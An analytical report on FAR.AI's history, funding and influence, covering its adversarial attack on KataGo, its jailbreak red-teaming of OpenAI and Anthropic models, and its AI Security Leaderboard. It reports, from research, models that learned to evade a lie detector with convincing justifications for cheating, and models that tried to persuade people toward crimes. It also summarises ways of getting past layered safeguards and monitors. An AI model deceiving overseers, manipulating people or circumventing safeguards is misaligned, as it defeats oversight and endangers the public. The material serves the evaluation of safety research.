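# FAR.AI's track record and influence on robustness research and alignment field-building

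## What FAR.AI is and what it says it has achieved

FAR.AI is a US nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and ways to repair them, and tries to get AI developers and governments to act on its findings. FAR.AI says Adam Gleave, its chief executive, and Karl Berzins, its president, co-founded it in July 2022. It also runs FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, California, for people who work on AI safety, and organises events. The best known are the Alignment Workshops, where machine learning researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

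Much of the research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI system keeps working as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A system can perform very well on ordinary inputs and still lack this robustness. FAR.AI showed this in its best-known research by defeating KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Research on chatbots mostly concerns safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway. Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, usually with the developer's agreement.

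Any judgement of FAR.AI also depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. Suppose FAR.AI reports a jailbreak and a company fixes the flaw. The impact is large if nobody else would have noticed the flaw for a year, but close to zero if the company's own testers would have found it the following week.

### From staffing service to research organisation

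"FAR" originally stood for Fund for Alignment Research, which was at first closer to a staffing service than a laboratory. The July 2022 post announcing the fund named four leaders, all AI safety researchers: Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University; Gleave and Scott Emmons, doctoral students at Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia. The post does not mention Berzins. The fund offered "a technical team as a service". It would recruit, train and manage engineers and communications specialists to work on established safety researchers' agendas, initially free of charge. It mainly helped its own four leaders, though it was also trying out collaborations with two university labs, Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge. In a job advertisement from the same month, *Operations Manager* (2022), the fund said it had six full-time-equivalent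 staff and saw room to grow at least tenfold.

The fund seems to have had backing about nine months before the founding date that FAR.AI gives. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $463,693 to the fund for research led by Perez on misalignment in language models, and described that grant as a follow-up to support from October 2021. In an undated entry, Open Philanthropy recommended another $425,800 so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers. The fund incorporated as a nonprofit in October 2022. Before that, it was a project of an existing charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, as FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency*, the page where it posts its tax filings and policies.

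This history makes it harder to judge how much credit the fund deserves for its early work. The results it listed at its launch included a method for training language models on written feedback and a competition to find tasks at which larger language models do worse. Perez and the other leaders had their own research agendas, and the fund supplied extra people to work on them. Its counterfactual impact is how much faster, larger or better those people made the work, which may be a lot but is less than full credit for the papers.

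### The record as FAR.AI tells it

The first full account was *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), published that December. By then the organisation had taken its present name and had 12 staff (11.5 full-time equivalents), five of whom did technical research. It reported 13 academic papers since July 2022, about 40 members at FAR.Labs, and events that had reached more than 160 machine learning researchers. The papers dealt with robustness, ways of teaching AI systems what people want, and methods for evaluating models. FAR.AI said they had appeared in leading peer-reviewed venues and pointed to coverage in the *Financial Times*, *The Times* and *Ars Technica*.

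A year later, in the first issue of its newsletter, *2024 Year in Review* (2024), FAR.AI reported 12 papers for the year, more than 1,000 visitor-days at FAR.Labs, and its largest workshops up to that point. Its research had turned towards language models. One project removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the team wrote that it had thought of the method in a morning and had it working by the evening. Other papers examined whether larger models resist attacks better, and whether Go programs could learn to withstand the attacks that had beaten them.

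The newsletter became quarterly in 2025. The *2025 Q1* (2025) issue lists four papers under review and reports that the Safe AI Forum, a project developed within FAR.AI, had left to become an independent organisation. In *2025 Q2* (2025), FAR.AI reported that one of its engineers had bypassed the strongest protections on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the day of the model's release, and that it was discussing fixes with Anthropic. In the third-quarter issue, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Google had made fixes after FAR.AI's findings, that FAR.AI had raised over $30 million, and that its team would double. The year's last issue, *From Discovery to Deployment*, announced a European Commission contract to assess whether AI models raise the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. By then, Berzins, previously chief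 operating officer, had become president.

In January 2026, FAR.AI set out its plans in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It intended to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, take on at least 20 fellows a year and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. By 2028 it aims to achieve "3-5 major technical breakthroughs", influence the safety standards that leading developers adopt, and inform key decision makers.

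The latest issue in the newsletter archive, *The Deception Problem* (2026), covers the first quarter of 2026 and focuses on AI systems that deceive their users or overseers. In one experiment, FAR.AI's researchers penalised models for setting off a lie detector, and the models sometimes learned to produce convincing justifications for cheating instead. The models stayed honest when the researchers set high penalties and also limited how far training could move a model from an honest original. The issue also reports that all 50 publicly downloadable models tested were vulnerable to some variant of a single kind of attack.

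FAR.AI's *News* page covers the rest of 2026, and much of it is about safeguard testing. In July the organisation published a ranking of developers' safeguards, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), based on how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Of the four models in the first edition, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no general-purpose jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. In November FAR.AI reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new Chinese model, and obtained harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

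Over these years FAR.AI also changed how it describes its purpose. In December 2023 it called itself "an AI safety research incubator and accelerator". It said it picked research directions too large for individual academics and of little interest to companies, tried several, and expanded the ones that went well. In 2026 it calls itself "an AI security research and adoption non-profit". It now describes a process that takes its own research through to use by developers and governments, supported by pre-release testing, consulting and public rankings.

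Success is harder to achieve under FAR.AI's newer description of itself. An incubator succeeds when it leads to a good line of research that would otherwise not have existed. If the aim is adoption, papers are only a means, and success depends on others changing what they do.

### Outputs and outcomes

Papers, workshop attendance, coworking members and visitor-days are outputs that FAR.AI made or hosted. Outsiders can count most of them, and there is little reason to doubt that FAR.AI is, broadly, a small organisation that publishes steadily and fills its events. The exact figures are less precise than they look. In the December 2023 overview, FAR.AI reports an event audience of more than 160 researchers in one place and around 150 participants at its two workshops that year in another. FAR.AI works from FAR.Labs, so the 40 members there probably include some of its 12 staff.

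What FAR.AI counts also changes from year to year. It reported the number of coworking members in 2023 but visitor-days in 2024, and the size of its whole staff in 2023 but only the number of researchers in 2026. The 2025 newsletters describe individual papers without giving an annual total. The number of papers is the one measure that carries over. FAR.AI reported 13 in its first 17 months and 12 in 2024, a modest rise in the yearly rate.

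An outcome is a change in what other people do. FAR.AI claims its boldest outcome in the January 2026 announcement, where it writes that its research "has influenced safety practices at major AI labs". It names no lab or practice there and cites no evidence. The newsletter from the third quarter of 2025 is more useful because FAR.AI names the companies and models, so anyone can compare its account with what the companies published. That comparison is necessary partly because FAR.AI was writing in part for donors, and most of its newsletters include an appeal for money. More important, only the company knows why it changed a safeguard, and a developer may hear about the same weakness from several testers at once.

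FAR.AI's rules make some of this evidence hard to get. Its consulting policy allows it to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it warns that it is "often unable to publicly comment" on such work, for instance on tests of unreleased models. It keeps the right to publish non-confidential insights and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. It also caps income from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting for them, at 10% of its revenue. These are sensible protections for an organisation that grades the companies it advises. But some of its influence may leave no public trace, and readers would then have only FAR.AI's word for it.

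FAR.AI's goals for 2028 are also only partly checkable. Anyone will be able to check whether it has 30 researchers and 20 fellows, but checking for "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" requires a definition of a breakthrough, which the announcement does not give. The closest FAR.AI comes is saying that its research directions could prove as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped turn language models into usable assistants. Very few results in the field meet that standard, and three to five of them by 2028 would be extraordinary for an organisation of any size.

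### Funding and outside assessments

In its January 2026 announcement, FAR.AI called the $30 million "a strong vote of confidence" from "a diverse group of leading organizations". Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies the funder's own entry, lists a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 over three years. If the 2025 total was close to $30 million, that grant made up more than nine-tenths of it. The other supporters FAR.AI names are Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

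According to Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, which draws on US tax filings, FAR.AI took in $8.1 million in 2023 and spent $2.8 million. Kindora also lists a programme expense ratio of 7,713%, plainly an error, so its figures deserve some caution. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, another compilation of filings, lists $31.5 million in grants from 14 funders between 2022 and 2025. Some of these grants are also in Open Philanthropy's database, so adding the two sources together would count some money twice. For example, a $645,750 grant for alignment projects appears in both, under the name of the Good Ventures Foundation in the filings.

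Not all of the income paid for FAR.AI's own work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists $12 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2024 for FAR.AI to pass on to other people's technical safety research, and the $645,750 went to independent researchers mentored by Perez. Income is therefore a poor guide to the size of FAR.AI's own programme. Even after the large 2025 grant, FAR.AI was seeking up to $4 million more a year to expand areas its donors did not cover. These included red-teaming, even though FAR.AI's most specific claims about changing company behaviour are based on that work.

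Large grants are some evidence of an organisation's quality. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $625,000 in general support in December 2022 and made several more grants before the $28.7 million. It has probably seen reports and budgets that the public has not, and it evidently thinks that FAR.AI can use the money well. But that is a judgement about future work, and it also depends on the importance of the problem and the shortage of other groups to fund. The grants don't show that a particular paper changed a particular safeguard. Because so much of the money comes from one funder, it also reflects far fewer independent opinions than a list of supporters suggests.

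The published reasons for the grants state their purpose but don't assess FAR.AI's earlier results. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* gives one sentence on what FAR.AI does and another assigning the grant to a focus area. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, on a $1.8 million grant from April 2024 for events and outreach, follows the same pattern, as does the entry for the 2025 grant.

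No independent review of FAR.AI as a whole has been found. Charity Navigator, a US service that rates nonprofits, has a page on the organisation, *FAR AI, Inc*, but has not given it a star rating because it has not received the public data it needs.

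## How other researchers have used its work on Go and language models

FAR.AI's best-known research is about Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, which the opponent can capture by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against the Go AI KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the program they trained.

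FAR.AI's researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it had learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed its weaknesses during training. If even KataGo had a serious weakness, many other AI systems probably had one too.

### How the attack works

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For each position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

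An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat a fixed opponent by exploiting its weaknesses. To find one, the researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen version of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. The adversary started with a random network. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

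An untrained adversary loses almost every game against a superhuman opponent, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually to versions with more search.

This training produced a strategy that exploits groups that form a ring. The adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures all of it, which usually decides the game. A human player would see the danger and defend, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

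The adversary won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, each at its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

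The researchers had the adversary play over 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even the best human players almost never beat those programs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

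The human games are some of the best evidence in the paper. They show that the adversary had found a general mistake, simple enough for a person to learn and common to programs that different teams had built, and had not just memorised moves that happened to confuse one network.

### The scoring-rule objection

The team's first attack was easier to dismiss. The workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* described an adversary that won over 99% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are beyond saving and remove them before scoring. The researchers used a computer scoring rule that skips this step, so a few of the adversary's doomed stones inside KataGo's territory could stop that territory from counting. A human might well have said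 that KataGo had won and that the attack exploited the scoring rule rather than a weakness in KataGo's play.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, that they had set it to play by them, and that they had switched off its features for human-style play. KataGo therefore lost under the rules it was meant to follow. That is a fair answer, but the second adversary's ring strategy is a much better one, because it captures a large group on the board, which counts under any scoring rule. Before training that adversary, the researchers changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

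Reviewers may also have had doubts. In a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19 where luigi and others discussed an *Ars Technica* article about the attack, one user reported that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had rejected the paper. ICML, another leading conference, published the version with the ring strategy in 2023.

### How much of it was new

KataGo's creator, David Wu, already knew about the underlying weakness. Posting as "lightvector" in the same forum's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he dated its discovery to about 2020 or 2021. He had tested other programs at the time and found that they also misjudged ring-shaped groups. Wu wrote that the new part was a program that steered games towards such groups by itself.

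Wu thinks the networks judge whether a group is safe by something like walking along it in every direction and adding up the features that protect it. If the group forms a ring, the walk never ends, so the network counts the same features repeatedly and judges the group far safer than it is. This shortcut works in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu based this theory partly on experiments in which he edited positions and watched the network's predictions change, but he stressed that he had not proved it.

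Researchers also used closely related methods outside FAR.AI. Gleave and others had used adversarial policies against simulated robots in 2020, before FAR.AI existed. At about the same time as the KataGo project, a separate group trained a similar adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, another Go program. The adversary won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. FAR.AI shares credit for the KataGo paper with researchers at MIT, Berkeley and Mila in Montreal.

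Someone would therefore probably soon have published a successful attack on a strong Go program. It is less clear that anyone would soon have shown how serious the ring weakness was. Go programmers had known about it for a year or more without turning it into a reliable way to win, and the AlphaZero attack involved far fewer than ten million visits.

### KataGo's response

The paper directly changed how KataGo was trained. Ring-shaped groups are so rare in professional games that Wu had struggled to find enough examples to train on, and he wrote that the adversary made them much easier to generate. From mid-December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a system learns to resist attacks by training on them. Go players later contributed more positions, and the share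 grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The evidence of influence is better here than for FAR.AI's claims about AI companies, because KataGo's developer, Wu, explained publicly what he changed and why. The change worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against a KataGo network from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes Wu's defence as partially successful.

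### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In FAR.AI's follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. One defence was Wu's adversarial training of KataGo, which they tested in networks from December 2023 and May 2024.

For another defense, the researchers trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play normal Go well.

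They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu suspected that this was why KataGo misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that their program reaches the level of top human players with enough search, and it won two of three games against professionals.

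The table shows how often the new adversaries won. All the figures come from Tseng and colleagues except the 27%, which is from the project's website.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
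| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu added examples of this attack and of the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network had trained on these examples but still lost most of its games to another ring attack.

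The vision transformer result counts against Wu's suspicion about convolutional networks. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would correct its mistake. They don't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

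Tseng and colleagues found that none of the defences withstood new attacks, but the defences did make attacking harder. The separately trained adversary easily beat the nine-round version of KataGo when it used 512 visits of search, but hardly ever when it used 4,096. The adversary's training also stalled at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo with that much search. The main difficulty is that each defence worked well against attacks the program had trained on but badly against variations on them, though humans find all the ring attacks much alike and about equally easy to stop.

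Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a far larger and more varied set of attacks, but the obstacle is the computing power needed to find them. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, where the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. That seems plausible, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

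### Researchers who took up the Go results

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), a group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, tested their own defence in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network alternates the convolutional layers of ordinary Go programs with transformer layers. They compared it with a conventional network of the same depth, training both on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the attack's probability of success was 70.44% against the conventional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary games.

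An earlier title of the paper began "ResTNet: Defense against Adversarial Policies", so resisting the KataGo attack was evidently a main purpose of the project. The result is encouraging and suggests that the type of network matters more than the vision transformer experiment alone implies. But Ju and colleagues measured the improvement on games from an existing adversary. The defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well against existing adversaries but failed against newly trained ones.

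Ti-Rong Wu, a member of the same group, is also the corresponding author of *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). The paper cites the attacks on KataGo as one reason to build programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive, since a superhuman program's judgement may be wrong. The solvers use different methods from the attacks.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID as an improvement on the KataGo attack. MADRID searches for many different situations in which a program plays badly. It is faster than the KataGo attack because it doesn't require training an adversary, and it works with more kinds of program.

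### Language models

FAR.AI has asked similar questions about language models, including whether larger ones resist attacks better. In one of FAR.AI's early papers in this area, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine and colleagues (2023) examined features that OpenAI had added to its service for software developers. They found that a small amount of extra training through this service, even on harmless examples, could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. They also found weaknesses in two other features and concluded that any addition to such a service can open a new way around its protections.

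The GPT-4 study bears more directly on commercial AI than the Go papers do, but it seems to have attracted modest academic attention. UPDF AI, a document service, lists 26 citations for it but doesn't give the date or source database for that count. Researchers have had less time to cite FAR.AI's later papers. Adam Gleave's entry in the bibliography dblp includes *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper on harmful material in training data, and a 2026 study of AI persuasion.

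### What the citation totals can show

Gleave's own citation count is much larger. Longterm Wiki's *Adam Gleave* reproduces his Google Scholar profile from 20 March 2026, which lists 7,467 citations. His annual citations rose from 624 in 2021 to 2,047 in 2025, a period that covers most of FAR.AI's existence. This growth may not reflect the organisation's influence, because papers go on collecting citations for years and some of his most cited work is older than FAR.AI.

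The clearest example is the software package presented in *Stable-Baselines3* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2021), which provides tested versions of standard reinforcement learning methods. These methods train a program through rewards. Gleave was one of the paper's six authors. Anyone who uses the package in an experiment has a reason to cite it, even if they have no interest in AI safety. According to Rankless' *Adam Gleave*, which draws on the OpenAlex database, the paper accounts for 739 of his 864 indexed citations, or about 86%.

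That percentage does not apply to the Google Scholar total, because the Rankless profile covers only eight papers, and a few of those seem to belong to a namesake who studied wildlife. Still, many of Gleave's citations are clearly to a paper that FAR.AI had no part in. Google Scholar also records about 1,200 citations from before 2022, when FAR.AI did not yet exist. But his total leaves out any FAR.AI paper that he did not co-author.

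Citation counts for individual papers would be a better guide, but they still count very different uses equally. Ju and colleagues built and tested a defence against the KataGo attack, and the paper on life-and-death problems mentions such attacks in its introduction, but each adds one citation. Wu's change to KataGo's training may not add any citations.

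## What AI companies and governments did with its findings

OpenAI described FAR.AI's testing in two of its system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. This is the clearest public evidence that a company used FAR.AI's findings.

### OpenAI's system cards

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out computer tasks for its user. The company had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it assumed it could and added layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to block dangerous answers about biology, and set up a system for banning users who asked for them.

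According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), FAR.AI tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which let it past some layers of safeguards but not all. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system. Even so, FAR.AI thought this monitoring was more robust than checking only the final answer, and it found ChatGPT agent harder to jailbreak for biological information than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it fixed the three vulnerabilities.

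FAR.AI spent twice as long, 80 hours, testing GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists several partial vulnerabilities that FAR.AI found, and one possible attack that got past the monitors but made the model's answers much worse. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found no attack that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers. OpenAI was addressing some of the weaknesses and planned to strengthen the system after release.

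FAR.AI gave a more dramatic account in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, writing that it had managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI had dealt with the vulnerability before release. The two organisations therefore differ on how complete the attack was and when OpenAI responded.

Both accounts could still be accurate. Account bans come after an attack, so they are not real-time safeguards, but OpenAI counts them among its protections and notes that one of FAR.AI's techniques would have triggered enforcement in practice. FAR.AI's newsletter also does not mention the quality of the answers. An attack that got poor answers past every monitor would be a full bypass by FAR.AI's description, but would not meet OpenAI's condition of high-quality output. If that is what happened, the omission matters a great deal, because a jailbreak is much less dangerous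 if it ruins the model's answers. OpenAI may also have fixed the most serious problem before release and left others for later.

OpenAI confirms that it acted on some of FAR.AI's findings. But FAR.AI was one of several testers, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, seems to have had more effect on both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In four rounds of testing before ChatGPT agent launched, UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and OpenAI patched them all. On GPT-5, one of UK AISI's jailbreaks got past every layer of safeguards without making the model less capable. OpenAI was patching it when the model's system card came out.

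UK AISI had advantages that FAR.AI may have lacked. It had worked with OpenAI for longer, and OpenAI had shown it the monitors' reasoning and the text of its biological content policy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how skilled FAR.AI's testers were.

OpenAI also paid 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack GPT-5. They worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which yielded information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon. Other testers made more than 28,000 attempts through a platform run by the company Gray Swan. With this many testers, someone else might have found FAR.AI's attacks, but OpenAI does not describe the attacks in enough detail for outsiders to check. FAR.AI probably made a modest contribution to GPT-5's safeguards.

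There is less evidence about Anthropic's response. FAR.AI reports that it worked with the company to reduce the weaknesses it had found in Claude Opus 4, but doesn't describe what Anthropic changed. UK AISI researcher Xander Davies said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that AISI was also working with Anthropic, so even a confirmed fix might not be due to FAR.AI.

### The persuasion test

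Fixing one jailbreak before a launch is a fairly small change. Whether a company keeps avoiding a problem in later models is a better test of influence, and FAR.AI's work on persuasion allows a rough check.

In August 2025 FAR.AI published the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to talk a simulated person into a belief or an act, not whether the attempt would work. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) reports that leading models almost always refuse to help a user commit a crime, but that many would readily try to persuade someone else to commit it. In the 2025 tests, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics.

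FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results. It then found that newer versions of their models made far fewer attempts, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Gleave wrote in the newsletter that the disclosure had led OpenAI and Google to make fixes.

By February 2026 the companies' models had diverged. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this increase depended on how long the model was set to reason. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when the researchers set it to reason briefly and about 25% when they let it reason at length. The setting made no difference to the other two models.

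There are some good reasons to think the disclosure helped. Safety tests usually involve asking a model directly for harmful help, so the companies could easily have missed this problem. The timing of the improvements also roughly fits, and Gleave may have heard from the companies why they made changes.

But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a new safety method that teaches a model to judge whether its answer is safe, not only whether the request looks malicious. That training might have reduced harmful persuasion without FAR.AI's help. GPT-5 also came out about two weeks before FAR.AI published its results, so the disclosure could have affected the model at launch only if FAR.AI had told OpenAI privately some time before.

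The evidence that FAR.AI influenced Google is weaker. Kowal and colleagues tested a series of Gemini Pro releases from the previous year and found that the rate of harmful attempts rose and fell sharply, with no overall trend. The improvement that followed FAR.AI's disclosure may have been one of these swings. Google also released Gemini 3 Pro despite knowing about a closely related problem. In its own safety report, Google reported that the model had a greater tendency to manipulate than earlier models, though it saw no evidence that the model was better at it. If the disclosure did lead to a fix, the fix does not seem to have lasted.

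### The AI Security Leaderboard

Private disclosure depends on a company's willingness to act. In July 2026, FAR.AI added public pressure by launching the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks companies' safeguards.

For the ranking in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first ran every attack on a small sample of the requests and used the full set only for attacks that did well. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

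The cost estimate is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations. For the models that withstood every attack, the estimate is a statistical lower limit.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
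| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The ranking is probably sound even if the dollar figures are rough. An attacker without FAR.AI's software would face different costs, but the difference between no successes and several hundred is too large for small errors to explain. An attack counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. When the team checked the graders against human judgements of 600 responses, they had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. The graders did not check whether the models' answers were accurate, so the results don't measure how much the answers would help a real attacker.

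They also don't show that the top two models are secure. The team left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal and tries again, because these cost too much to run on this scale. Such attacks can work especially well against strong safeguards. Gleave acknowledged in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. In December 2025 Davies reported that UK AISI had jailbroken every leading model it tested, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some of them.

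FAR.AI published the leaderboard with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must resist the kinds of easily found jailbreaks used in the test when the request concerns mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several defences, including separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity.

These defences were already in use. Timm and colleagues write that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have come from more than a year of work by the developers, and they point to the layered systems that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. In this case, the companies mostly influenced FAR.AI rather than the reverse. FAR.AI added lessons from its own red-teaming, and it had examined OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning a year earlier. Its main contribution is to turn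 the practices of the best-defended companies into a test of their competitors, with public results.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two companies whose safeguards FAR.AI reports helping to improve in 2025. Their good results are consistent with that help having mattered. But companies that take safeguards seriously are also more likely to work closely with outside testers, so the two could have done well even if FAR.AI's advice had made little difference.

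Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies a full version of the report so that they could correct errors and improve their security. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told a journalist that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. Jailbreaks do differ in severity, but FAR.AI had tested only for some of the most serious kinds of misuse. An Anthropic spokesperson attributed Claude's result to the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to the journalist's request for comment. Neither Google's statement nor Anthropic's mentioned any change made because of the report.

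In press coverage of FAR.AI's findings, Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that every developer should adopt the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and asked why some had not. Gleave said the results showed that companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

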